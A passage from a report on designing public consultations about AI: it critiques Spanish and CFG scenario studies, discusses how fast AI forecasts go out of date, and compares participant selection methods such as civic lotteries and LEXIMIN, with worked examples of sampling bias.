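The office set such systems aside and considered only uses of AI that researchers had already evaluated, because it thought these were a better guide to public action than capabilities nobody has seen. This choice is defensible, and it produced figures that ministers can use. But evidence about what AI does today cannot show that advanced AI is a century away.

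The headline figures also tend to be optimistic. In the executive summary, AI frees family doctors from up to five consultations a day. According to the notes on method, this assumes AI takes over all their writing and paperwork. With the time savings researchers have measured for writing tasks, the figure is two. The summary also gives a 22-day cut in waiting times for specialists, which is the top of a range of nine to 22 days for neurology. Participants weighing shorter waits against the loss of a human decision would need both ends of these ranges.

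The office sketches three scenarios for wages. In one, AI mainly helps better-educated workers, and wage inequality grows. In another, it helps people with middling qualifications or little experience, and the office estimates that AI could complement the work of almost 65% of Spanish workers. In the third, AI outperforms most skilled workers at most of their tasks, their incomes fall, and the gains go to the owners of capital and companies. Only this scenario includes anything like advanced AI, and the office considers it unlikely before 2040.

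The policy chapter starts from the assurance that AI will not bring an "exponential and uncontrollable" revolution and that the public sector will be able to steer it. Eight of its twelve priority actions would spread AI or build Spain's own capacity through grants, training, research, shared data and public software. The other four are a treaty on autonomous and nuclear weapons, audits of AI models, a cybersecurity protocol and higher taxes on wealth and capital. None of the twelve would slow or stop the development of more capable systems.

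Citizens had no part in the study. The twelve experts were mostly professors and heads of research institutes, along with managers from Microsoft and Google and the chief executive of the cybersecurity firm S2 Grupo. Four government bodies gave technical support. The public's views appear in an endnote of survey results, which reports that 83% of Spaniards think AI regulation should focus on controlling how the technology develops and works. According to the same endnote, people's fears are partly due to technology companies' influence on the media. The National Office of Foresight and Strategy says on its website that it used ChatGPT and Copilot to find areas where AI could make a difference, which gave it a first approximation of the main themes.

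The study's introduction contains three very good workshop questions. Should an AI system or a judge decide a court case? Should a patient learn of a serious illness from a machine or from a professional who can stay with them? Would people be comfortable if hiring depended on AI alone? The office writes that society can decide whether to delegate such tasks even where AI is faster and more efficient, but unfortunately it did not ask anyone. It never claimed to be running a participatory exercise, so the study is not a sham consultation. It would be a problem, though, if a ministry gave the study to workshop participants as a briefing. They could discuss which services should get AI first, but they would already have read that advanced AI is not a serious prospect and that government can manage whatever comes.

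### The scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, devoted *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) entirely to advanced AI. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, compared with four when scenarios are built on two axes. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these after comments from outside experts. The scenarios fall into five families: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. CFG chose not to say how likely the scenarios are.

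One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most capable or dangerous models. The questions therefore allow for a slowdown from the outset, and one of the Diplomacy scenarios is called "Unstable Pause". But in both endings of Diplomacy the slowdown follows a major AI accident, and someone might well want the agreement without the accident.

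CFG published the factors it dropped and its reasons, so readers can see what else the set leaves out. It left "public backlash" out of the final nine. CFG defined this as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, and reasoned that it matters mainly by making an agreement or an end to scaling more likely. That reasoning is sound, but it leaves citizens without a major role in the scenarios. CFG also dropped job losses, which it treated as a consequence of other factors. It omitted futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. Participants given this set could not choose a future in which open models turn out well, and they would find little about their own work or daily life.

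These choices suit CFG's readers, who are mainly policymakers. Its 20 outside experts came from universities, civil society and government, and CFG deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry. No lay people took part. Several of the experts work on forecasting AI or on its most serious risks, which may explain why the nine questions concern rivalry, misuse and control far more than who benefits.

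A ministry could still use the nine questions and the discarded factors as a checklist, choose two that its participants have a stake in, and write new stories about ordinary people. It should also drop loaded titles such as "Silicon Blackmail" and "Licensed Utopia".

### How quickly scenarios of AI go out of date

Both *HispanIA 2040* and CFG's scenarios describe AI as it stood in early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced considerably since. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Mills mentions an Anthropic breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, and writes that advances in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent. Castro reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to ask whether their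 companies could safely release some internal models.

Forecasts have moved even more abruptly. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI, revises its estimates several times a year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Until then, the most any of them had given it was an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the same update, they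 put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion. They are also not independent of CFG, since Kokotajlo and Lifland were both among its 20 experts, so a ministry that consults both organisations is partly consulting the same people.

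Even so, several assumptions of early 2025 will no longer do as the basis of a scenario.

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General AI will probably not exist this century (*HispanIA 2040*) | Prominent forecasters think it could arrive within about a year, so at least one scenario must include it. |
| It is uncertain whether AI can produce original scientific knowledge (*HispanIA 2040*) | It can in mathematics, as Anthropic's breakthrough shows. |
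| No AI can carry out by itself the varied, complex tasks in most skilled jobs (*HispanIA 2040*) | This is doubtful in software and less clear elsewhere. A scenario should name the job. |
| Whether agents can reliably complete tasks of more than five steps is an open question (CFG) | In software, at least, they can. |
| AI either speeds up AI research threefold or does not (CFG) | AI already speeds it up, probably by less than that, so a yes-or-no question hides what is happening. |

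The questions about the judge, the doctor and the job interview have dated much less. If anything, they are more pressing now that AI can do more of that work. Organisers who focus on such questions, and treat AI's capabilities as hypothetical, have less to rewrite when forecasts change.

### A rule for dating and revising scenarios

Two existing practices are worth copying. The first is regular revision. The appliedAI Institute looks no more than three years ahead, scans for new developments every month, reviews its probabilities every quarter and plans a full new edition every year. It numbers each version, lists the changes with reasons and keeps the old versions available. The second practice is to check a scenario publicly against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario from the previous year with what had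 happened and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. In November, their group calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. The measures differ, but a team that had discarded the scenario in February as too fast would have regretted it by the end of the year.

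A workshop team can manage with a shorter rule:

1. Print three things on every scenario: the year it describes, the date of the newest evidence behind it, and a version number.
2. List the three to five claims about AI on which the story depends, and for each one an event that would prove it wrong. The last hospital story above depends on the claim that the old system misses some rare tumours, and a good trial could refute it.
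3. Check these claims every month during preparation and again in the week before the workshop. If one has failed, rewrite the story or drop it. A quarterly check alone is too slow, because a team that read the August forecasts and met in mid-November would have missed the shift.
4. Use the same version at every table and in every town, or differences between the groups will mean nothing.
5. Publish each result with the version that participants read. If a claim fails later, mark the preferences that relied on it. Someone who accepted rapid development because she had read that general AI was a century away should have the chance to think again, while her wish for a human judge probably still stands.

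Because recruitment is slow, the team should settle the question first, then send the invitations, and finish the technical details of the scenarios last.

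## Ways of choosing participants

Suppose a ministry of social affairs is planning a workshop for 40 people on whether AI should decide disability benefit claims. Before it selects participants, it has to decide whether it wants a wide range of ideas or an estimate of what the population prefers, because each aim requires a different group.

### A range of ideas or an estimate of opinion

To get a range of ideas, the ministry should seek diversity, meaning people whose experience of the subject differs as much as possible. If 4% of adults claim disability benefit (all figures for this ministry are invented), a random group of 40 would contain one or two claimants on average, but the chance of it containing none is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%. That risk is too high, since claimants know things about the system that nobody else in the room does, so the ministry might reserve 12 seats for them.

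Those 12 seats make the workshop an inaccurate measure of public opinion. If 75% of claimants and 25% of other people object to automated decisions, then 9 of the 12 claimants and 7 of the other 28 participants will object, which is 40% of the workshop. In the population, where claimants are 4%, the figure is 0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 25%, or 27%.

To make an estimate, the organisers need to know each person's chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. If the ministry had drawn its 12 claimants at random from all claimants, and the other 28 at random from everyone else, an analyst could weight the claimants' answers to count as 4% of the total instead of 30%. That would bring the estimate back to about 27%, with a wide margin of error because the groups are so small. If a charity had picked the 12, weighting would not fix the estimate, because nobody would know how they differed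 from other claimants.

People often call a group "representative" when it matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This is a weaker standard than giving each person a known chance of selection, because organisers could match all three traits by choosing only people they know.

### What European projects have done

Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed how European projects choose and use participants. (This Andersen is not the one who described the Danish workshops.) They asked who counts as a stakeholder, what role stakeholders play, which methods organisers use to involve them, and what difficulties arise. They searched the academic database Scopus and found 198 articles published between 2003 and 2016. They kept 95 after reading the abstracts, then narrowed these to 30 that adequately described the participants,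 what they did and how. They left out conceptual papers, papers that merely mentioned stakeholders, and papers that covered only the finished scenarios. Most of the 30 concern land, water, energy or cities, and none is about AI.

Only five of the 30 projects explicitly reported including citizens, and some used the word loosely. Most of the people they counted as citizens were in effect stakeholders. In ALPSCAPE, a Swiss project on mountain regions, the general public consisted mainly of teachers and pastors nominated by others. ADVISOR, a project on a Portuguese river basin, invited leaders of environmental and women's groups, teachers, and presidents of student associations. MontanAqua, on water in the Swiss Alps, interviewed citizens at the start but left them out of the workshop that built the scenarios.

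The articles were usually vague about selection. Some did not discuss it, and others mentioned a "stakeholder analysis" without giving details. Andersen and colleagues kept only the articles with a decent description of participants, so the ones they discarded were presumably even vaguer.

They distinguish five types of participant. The examples here are for the workshop on disability benefit.

| Type | What they contribute | Example |
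|---|---|---|
| Experts | Knowledge of the topic | A computer scientist who tests such systems for errors |
| Stakeholder representatives | The position of an organisation with a stake | The policy officer of a disability charity |
| Personal stakeholders | Their own experience and interests | A man whose claim the agency refused |
| "Remarkable people" | Unusual or inventive thinking | A novelist who writes about bureaucracy |
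| Citizens | The views of the general public | A bus driver with no connection to the benefit |

These types of participant overlap. Some of the best-informed experts work for organisations with a stake in the result. The researchers who run a project are often experts in its subject too, so they may influence the outcome without meaning to. The problem is especially serious for advanced AI, because many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that sell them. Organisers should therefore state in each invitation the capacity in which the person is attending.

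The review stops at 2016, but later reviews don't suggest much progress. Fejzic and Usher (2024), in *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum*, looked for articles from 2018 to 2023 on workshops in EU climate and energy research. Their search found 1,463 articles, of which 11 qualified. Six did not say how the organisers had identified stakeholders, three described an informal approach, and two used a structured method. Only two defined "stakeholder". Eleven articles from one field cannot establish a trend. The review of urban projects by Neuhoff and colleagues also runs to 2023, but it groups projects by participants, methods and goals rather than by how organisers selected people.

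### Lists, nominations and quotas

The simplest method is a desk list. The team writes down all the stakeholders it can think of, often scores them for interest and influence, and invites those with the highest scores. This is quick, and it makes sense when a ministry needs the cooperation of particular bodies. But Kendall, Raley and colleagues (2024) argue that such methods favour influential people who are easy to reach over disenfranchised groups, and propose adding impact as a third criterion. A claimant who belongs to no organisation and has never heard of the ministry's plan would score low on influence and interest but very high on impact. Andersen and colleagues report that one project in Greenland used a much cruder criterion, selecting people for their active engagement in public debate. For AI, this would select people who already appear on television.

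In snowballing, or co-nomination, the team asks each person on a short list to name others, then asks those people in turn, until few new names appear. This can find people whom a desk search would miss, such as a caseworker whom all her colleagues consult about difficult claims. It takes time but little money. However, people nominate their acquaintances, so well-connected people are much more likely to be invited than isolated ones. Asking everyone to name somebody who disagrees with them would help a bit.

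A more disciplined method is Prospex-CQI, whose initials stand for criteria, quota and individuals. CLIMSAVE, a project on adapting to climate change, used it, and Gramberger, Zellmer and colleagues (2015), in *Stakeholder integrated research (STIR)*, describe the wider approach to stakeholders that they tested in that project. The team takes three steps:

1. **Criteria.** Define the categories of stakeholder.
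2. **Quota.** Set a minimum number of participants for every category.
3. **Individuals.** Look for people who fit the categories, and check that the whole group meets every minimum.

The order matters because a team that starts with names will be tempted to invent categories for people it already wants. If the ministry has promised four seats to people whose claims the agency refused, it has to find four, even if it knows none. It still chooses which four, and may well prefer people who are articulate and polite. So the method can produce a diverse group, but each person's chance of being selected is unknown. Andersen and colleagues found no clear figures on what selection costs, but they think that lists, nominations and explicit criteria probably take similar effort. If so, a team has little reason to stop at a plain list.

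Organisers can also reserve places by role, as the Danish workshops did with four roles. This amounts to a quota system with very few categories. It is easy to explain, but a ministry could fill all ten citizen places with retired engineers without breaking the rule.

### Recruitment for diversity and the open call

Recruitment for maximum diversity applies the same idea to the general public. Organisers choose the traits on which participants should differ, then look for residents who fill the gaps, as CIMULACT did with age, education and occupation. Any agreement among people who differ so much is interesting in itself. Most of the effort goes into the search, because the people who are missing tend to be the hardest to find.

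*Sustainable futures* (Campos, Limão and colleagues) reports on workshops in five cities where participants imagined democratic participation in 2050. The organisers recruited 143 people and sought "diversity, rather than representativeness". They selected by age, gender, education and employment, and tried to include a minimum number of people from vulnerable groups, such as migrants and the unemployed. They also asked about interest in sustainability, membership of parties and associations, and earlier participation. They did not select by political views, and acknowledge that the group may have leaned left. A team working on AI should probably ask how often people use it and whether they think it threatens their job, because a group of varied ages could still consist entirely of AI enthusiasts.

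With an open call, organisers advertise and either accept everyone who comes forward or choose among them. It is the cheapest way to reach the public, and it attracts people who have already thought about the subject. The five cities recruited differently, which allows a rough comparison. The last column is the sum of the published percentages for bachelor's, postgraduate and master's degrees among questionnaire respondents.

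| City | How organisers found people | Respondents | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | Open call | 30 | 83% |
| Rome | Open call | 17 | 83% |
| Ljubljana | Open call | 24 | 63% |
| Potsdam | Invitations to over 2,000 people on the city register | 27 | 59% |
| Lisbon | Recruitment company | 30 | 54% |

Barcelona's open call went out through social media, newsletters, libraries and civic centres, and of the 30 people who responded, 25 were women and four were men. But the open call can't fully explain who took part, because Ljubljana's group had hardly more graduates than Potsdam's, the groups are tiny, and the cities differ in other ways. The safest conclusion is that organisers who want a diverse group can only select from the people who apply.

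Fejzic and Usher combined an open call with snowballing for their three online workshops on European energy research. They advertised on LinkedIn and X, asked project partners for names, and admitted everyone who signed up. Of the 85 who attended, 56 came from universities or research institutes, 8 from the private sector and 3 from non-profit organisations and NGOs. There were 64 men and 20 women. Fejzic and Usher recommend that organisers use an established selection method, but they did not use one themselves because the number of people who signed up was manageable.

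### The civic lottery

By October 2023 the OECD had counted 733 representative deliberative processes, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. The usual way to fill such a panel is a two-stage civic lottery.

*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that the first stage, inviting residents at random, is straightforward in the Nordic countries because they have central population registers. In Germany, municipalities keep the registers, so organisers first sample municipalities and then residents within them. Residents who accept form a pool of volunteers, and each gives details such as their age and education.

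The pool of volunteers rarely resembles the population. Procaccia (2022), in *A More Perfect Algorithm*, gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, whose organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Of these volunteers, 63% had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of Britons.

The second stage corrects for this with quotas. A panel of 40 might have to include 19 to 21 women. If the quotas cover only one trait, organisers can draw at random within each group, a technique called stratified sampling. Suppose the ministry wants 12 graduates and 28 non-graduates, and 120 graduates and 70 non-graduates volunteer. Each graduate then has a 10% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has a 40% chance. These chances have to be unequal to correct the skew in the pool of volunteers.

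Drawing a panel is much harder when it must meet quotas on several traits. Climate Assembly UK used seven traits, including views on climate change, so each person counted towards seven quotas at once. Even finding one panel that meets all the quotas can be hard for a computer.

The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that organises lotteries to choose panel members, used to fill the seats one by one with a computer program. At each step, the program identified the group in shortest supply relative to its quota and picked a volunteer from it at random. If it could no longer meet the quotas, it started again. The resulting panels met the quotas, but the method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen.

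For example, a volunteer who belongs to an overrepresented group on every trait may be left without a place. The program keeps selecting other people first, such as those without a degree or those who are not worried about the climate. These people also count toward the places for each sex, age group and home region, and so take up places that she could have filled.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, used a "ratio product" to measure how overrepresented a volunteer's traits were in the pool. They divided each trait's share of the pool by its share of the seats under the quotas, then multiplied the results. A volunteer with seven traits, each 1.5 times as common in the pool as in the seats, has a ratio product of 1.5⁷, or about 17. Volunteers with the highest ratio products consistently had some of the lowest chances of being selected.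 At Climate Assembly UK, according to Procaccia, some volunteers had a chance below 0.03%, although the same quotas would have allowed everyone at least 2.6%.

In the typical lottery that Flanigan and colleagues studied, the volunteer least likely to be selected had less than a hundredth of the average chance. A greater willingness to volunteer can't make up for this gap. Only 2–5% of people accept an invitation, so even someone certain to accept is only 20–50 times as likely to do so as the average person.

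### Making the chances as equal as the quotas allow

Flanigan and colleagues built an algorithm called LEXIMIN to replace the old program. It assigns probabilities to whole panels instead of choosing people one at a time. A volunteer's chance of being selected is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. LEXIMIN sets the panels' probabilities so that the lowest chance among volunteers is as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest as far as it can, and so on.

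A small example shows how this works. There are four seats and 16 volunteers. The quotas require two graduates and two non-graduates, and also two people who use AI every week and two who do not. Three kinds of panel satisfy them:

- two graduates who don't use AI and two non-graduates who do;
- one person from each of the four combinations;
- two graduates who use AI and two non-graduates who don't.

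A program that always produced the first kind of panel would meet every quota, but half the volunteers would never get a seat. To find something fairer, let *x* be the average number of AI-using graduates on the panel. The pool has six of them, so each has an *x*/6 chance of a seat. The quotas require equally many non-graduates who don't use AI, and the pool has only two, so each has an *x*/2 chance. The other two combinations have four volunteers each, and each of these eight people has a (2 − *x*)/4 chance. Raising *x* improves the AI-using graduates' chances but lowers those of the eight. The lowest chance is therefore highest when *x*/6 = (2 − *x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1.2.

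| Volunteers | Always the first kind of panel | LEXIMIN | Every valid panel equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 graduates who use AI | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| 4 graduates who don't | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| 4 non-graduates who use AI | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| 2 non-graduates who don't | 0% | 60% | 46% |

The quotas rule out perfect equality, which would mean 25% for everyone. Giving the AI-using graduates 25% would leave the two middle groups with 12.5% and raise the last group to 75%.

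A real lottery has far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few valid ones and calculates the fairest probabilities for those. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most and recalculates, until no further panel would help. On ten real lotteries, this took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop. The least favoured volunteer's chance of selection was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance, whereas under the old program at least one volunteer had almost no chance in nine of the ten lotteries. The software is free, so a ministry has no good reason to use a less fair program.

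The final draw can be public. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the probabilities into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew three digits with lottery machines to choose one. Every volunteer could check how many of the panels included them. A public draw seems well worth copying for AI, where people who lose the argument may suspect that a company or a ministry chose the participants.

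One weakness of LEXIMIN is that many different lotteries give the same individual chances, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out. In the small example, organisers could reach LEXIMIN's figures by choosing one person from each combination in 80% of draws and the third kind of panel in the rest. They could also choose the third kind in 60% of draws and the first kind in 40%. No volunteer's chance would change, but the panel would then never contain more than two of the four combinations, and non-graduates who use AI would never sit on a panel with non-graduates who don't.

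Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, makes every valid panel equally likely. In the example, 192 of the 243 valid panels include all four combinations. MAXENTROPY makes volunteers' chances less equal, as the last column of the table shows. On 47 real lotteries, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4% with MAXENTROPY, 8.0% with LEXIMIN and 2.1% with the old program. On 39 lotteries, MAXENTROPY's panels contained about a tenth more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. A slower version aims for LEXIMIN's chances and keeps nearly all of the extra variety, but it could handle only 48 of the 86 lotteries in the collection. MAXENTROPY looks like the better choice for a workshop held mainly to gather ideas, but LEXIMIN is easier to defend where volunteers will ask whether they had a fair chance.

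People can also lie about their traits. If one of the six AI-using graduates claimed to have no degree and never to use AI, LEXIMIN would raise her chance of selection from 20% to 37%. De Azevedo and Gölz note that a group of liars in a large pool can push a member's chance close to 100%. Organisers should be wary of quotas on traits they cannot check, such as AI use. Other work limits the highest chance as well as raising the lowest. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) takes this approach to equality and also tries to choose panels that will still come close to the quotas after some members drop out.

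A civic lottery is a better basis for estimating what the public wants than the other methods here, but it is not equivalent to a random sample of the population. Organisers know each volunteer's chance of being picked from the pool for the panel, but not each resident's chance of entering the pool, and no selection algorithm can correct for that.

### Forty seats under three methods

The ministry's workshop would have very different participants depending on the selection method. For the lottery, suppose that 30% of adults have a degree. If the ministry sends 10,000 letters and 4% of the people invited accept, it gets 400 volunteers.

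| Method | Who would get the 40 seats |
|---|---|
| Desk list | 10 officials from the ministry and the benefits agency, 8 people from software companies, 8 academics, 6 staff of disability charities, 4 trade unionists, 4 lawyers |
| Prospex-CQI | 12 claimants (at least 4 of whom the agency has refused), 6 family carers, 6 caseworkers, 4 doctors who write assessments, 4 developers, 4 judges who hear appeals, 4 taxpayers with no connection to the benefit |
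| Civic lottery | About 20 women and 20 men, 12 graduates and 28 others, from all age groups and regions; probably one or two claimants, possibly none |

The people on the desk list could tell the ministry what the agency's computers can handle and who is likely to sue, but they would be poor judges of what it is like to be refused by a machine. The Prospex-CQI group would probably find the most problems and the most ways around them, but a vote among its members would not show what anyone else thinks. The lottery group would show the ministry how people with no particular stake weigh a faster decision against one made by a human.

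If the ministry wants both kinds of information, it could draw 28 people by civic lottery and 12 by a separate lottery among claimants. The agency already has the claimants' addresses and would send their letters itself, so it would not have to share their names. The two groups could sit at the same tables if the organisers recorded their answers separately. Twelve claimants are far too few for meaningful percentages, so the ministry should report the reasons they give instead.

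## How selection fails, with numbers

A ministry needs to decide whose opinion it wants before any method of selection can help. "The public" may mean everyone who lives in a country, its voters, its citizens wherever they live, or everyone a decision will affect. If the team planning the workshop on disability benefit doesn't choose among these, whoever picks the mailing list will make the choice by accident.

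### No defined population

When selection fails, the final report usually gives percentages without saying whom they describe. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), more than 490 people volunteered for 12 places on a British panel. The Sortition Foundation drew the 12 at random and balanced them on several traits, including past experience of AI. But it had written only to people on an opt-in list of potential participants, so even a careful draw could not show what British adults in general think.

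A Swiss team avoided this problem by reporting who could have received an invitation letter. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over in French-speaking Switzerland.

Official lists have gaps too. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. Suppose a register omits 8% of adults, and 70% of those omitted object to automated benefit decisions, compared with 40% of the adults on it. Then 42.4% of all adults object, but even a perfect survey of the register would give 40%.

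An error of 2.4 points is small, and it matters less than the fact that nobody in the room will know what it is like to deal with a benefits agency without a fixed address. The team can write a one-sentence definition of the population before it looks for a list, then reach the people missing from the list through shelters or advice centres. If that costs too much, the team should limit its claims to the people on the list.

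### Refused invitations

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline or never answer. Spada and Peixoto found 343 usable response rates in the OECD's collection of such processes. The median was 4%, nine in ten were below 11%, and only four exceeded 40%. About half the cases have no response rate, and the available rates are not all defined the same way. For example, the organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the organisers could have reported a response rate of either 55% or 23%.

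Foresight teams that invite stakeholders by name may get a higher response, but each absence matters more. Andersen and colleagues describe a project on Swedish forests whose organisers invited 70 stakeholders to a half-day workshop, and only 14 came. Many of the people the organisers wanted ran very small businesses and could not afford to give up the time without pay. A workshop on AI would have the same trouble attracting a two-person software firm, while a large AI company can send someone whose job is to attend such meetings.

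*Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) collects the experience of researchers who ran 23 scenario projects in 17 countries. The projects had between 14 and 167 participants and averaged 52. In eight projects, the researchers reported too little diversity or continuity among participants. Powerful actors such as industry, large landowners or decision-makers were absent or too few in eight projects, which damaged those projects' credibility. The researchers reported the absence of powerless people in only three.

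That last number is probably too low. The researchers were judging their own projects, and an organiser will notice the absence of a minister they expected more readily than that of a day labourer they never thought of inviting. The 23 projects are also not a random sample. They do show that workshops can bring in new people, since four of them included women, young people or others whom local decision-makers usually exclude.

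Jacquet, cited by Spada and Peixoto, found six reasons why people refuse an invitation to an assembly: they concentrate on their private lives, feel they have nothing to contribute, dislike public meetings, have other plans, distrust politics or expect the event to change nothing. Organisers can deal with some of these. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) passes on advice from the EU project EU-CIEMBLY to provide childcare, transport and digital training, but gives no measurements of how much these help. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, lists decision-makers' commitment among the key factors behind high response rates and low drop-out.

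Paying participants is fair, but it doesn't make volunteers typical. Austria's Good Council, a private assembly that decided how to give away an heiress's €25 million, paid its members generously and attracted wide media attention. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) still found social biases in who wanted to join, although organisers could reduce these when drawing members. Compulsion doesn't fully remove bias either. American juries often have too many white, older and educated members, according to Spada and Peixoto.

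Interviews are a good way to include stakeholders who cannot attend a workshop. In one project that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, only 2 of 40 people refused to be interviewed. Interviewees cannot respond to the other participants, but interviewing a busy caseworker for an hour is far better than guessing what she would have said.

### Volunteers with different opinions

A low response rate does little harm if people who refuse hold the same opinions as people who accept. When they do not, a short formula gives the size of the error. Let *p* be a person's chance of accepting an invitation, and let *y* be 1 if that person favours a proposal and 0 if not. With random invitations, people appear among the volunteers in proportion to *p*, so the volunteers' average opinion will be about mean(*py*) / mean(*p*). Subtracting the population's true average, mean(*y*), leaves:

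error = covariance(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*)

The covariance is mean(*py*) − mean(*p*) × mean(*y*). It is positive if supporters of the proposal are more willing to attend than opponents, negative if they are less willing, and zero if willingness and opinion have no linear relationship.

In this invented case, a ministry asks whether AI should decide claims for disability benefit:

| Group | Share of adults | Accept the invitation | Share of volunteers | In favour |
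|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about AI | 20% | 8% | 42% | 90% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 2% | 26% | 50% |
| Worried about AI | 30% | 4% | 32% | 10% |

Among all adults, 46% are in favour, and the average chance of accepting is 3.8%. The covariance between being in favour and the chance of accepting is 0.0206 − 0.038 × 0.46, or 0.00312. Dividing by 0.038 gives an error of 0.082, about 8 points. Therefore, 54% of the volunteers are in favour, a majority that does not exist among all adults.

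People worried about AI get 32% of the places instead of 30%, so a team that checked only whether critics of AI had come would notice nothing wrong. Indifferent people make up half of all adults but get only a quarter of the places, and they are the most likely to ask whether the ministry should spend the money on something else.

Sending ten times as many letters would leave the error at 8 points. A reminder that doubled every group's acceptance rate would not change it either, because the covariance and the average rate would both double. But if better pay and a shorter day raised each rate by 10 percentage points, to 18%, 12% and 14%, the error would fall to about 2 points. Organisers should therefore spend their effort on the people least likely to come.

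Quotas for age and education may not help. Suppose that 30% of adults are graduates, that graduates are twice as likely to accept an invitation as other people with the same attitude to AI, and that the mix of attitudes is the same in both groups. Graduates would make up 46% of the volunteers, and a quota would bring them down to the correct 30%. But enthusiasts would make up 42% of the volunteers in both groups, so they would still have 42% of the seats. The same is true of age if each age group contains the same mix of attitudes. If graduates were keener on AI than other people, the quota would remove only the part of the error connected with education.

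Demographic quotas are still worth having. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not use them, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that the assembly's participants more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. One question in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) is how well demographic and political traits can stand in for an attitude that the quotas omit.

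Two Swedish assemblies suggest that demographic traits are a rather poor proxy for people's views. Daw's *Who's in the Room?* compares members' answers before deliberation with those of national samples. A panel on food, with quotas only for place and demographic traits, differed significantly on 9 of 16 questions. Its members were more concerned about the climate and more in favour of government intervention. A climate assembly that also had quotas for voting intention and worry about the climate differed significantly on only 3 of 26. That assembly also offered more money, so the closer match cannot be attributed to the quotas alone, and in a small group a statistical test can miss a fairly large difference. Both assemblies lacked the most extreme sceptics of climate policy.

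Talukder and Paulis, in *Reconsidering Diversity*, found a similar problem in Luxembourg, Britain and Poland. Members of citizens' assemblies and similar panels were more interested in politics than the general population, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also had distinct views on the topics under discussion.

### Who accepts an invitation about AI

The Swiss assembly provides some of the best evidence on AI because its organisers sent a questionnaire with the invitation. Of the 7,000 people who received a letter, 734 answered the questions, and 177 (2.5% of those invited) said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members, with targets for age, sex, education and political position.

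| | Answered (734) | Volunteered (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Among respondents who gave a political position, these figures imply that about 15% of people on the right volunteered, compared with about 25% of everyone else. The draw corrected the excess of graduates but only part of the political gap. EPFL is in Vaud, so distance may explain why Vaud residents volunteered more often.

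Far more people were lost earlier, when nine in ten did not answer. The EPFL AI Center suspects that short deadlines and a technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Its comparison of the three groups covers place, sex, education and politics but not attitudes to AI, even though the 734 had answered questions about those. Publishing a comparison of attitudes would take almost no effort and would show whether enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer.

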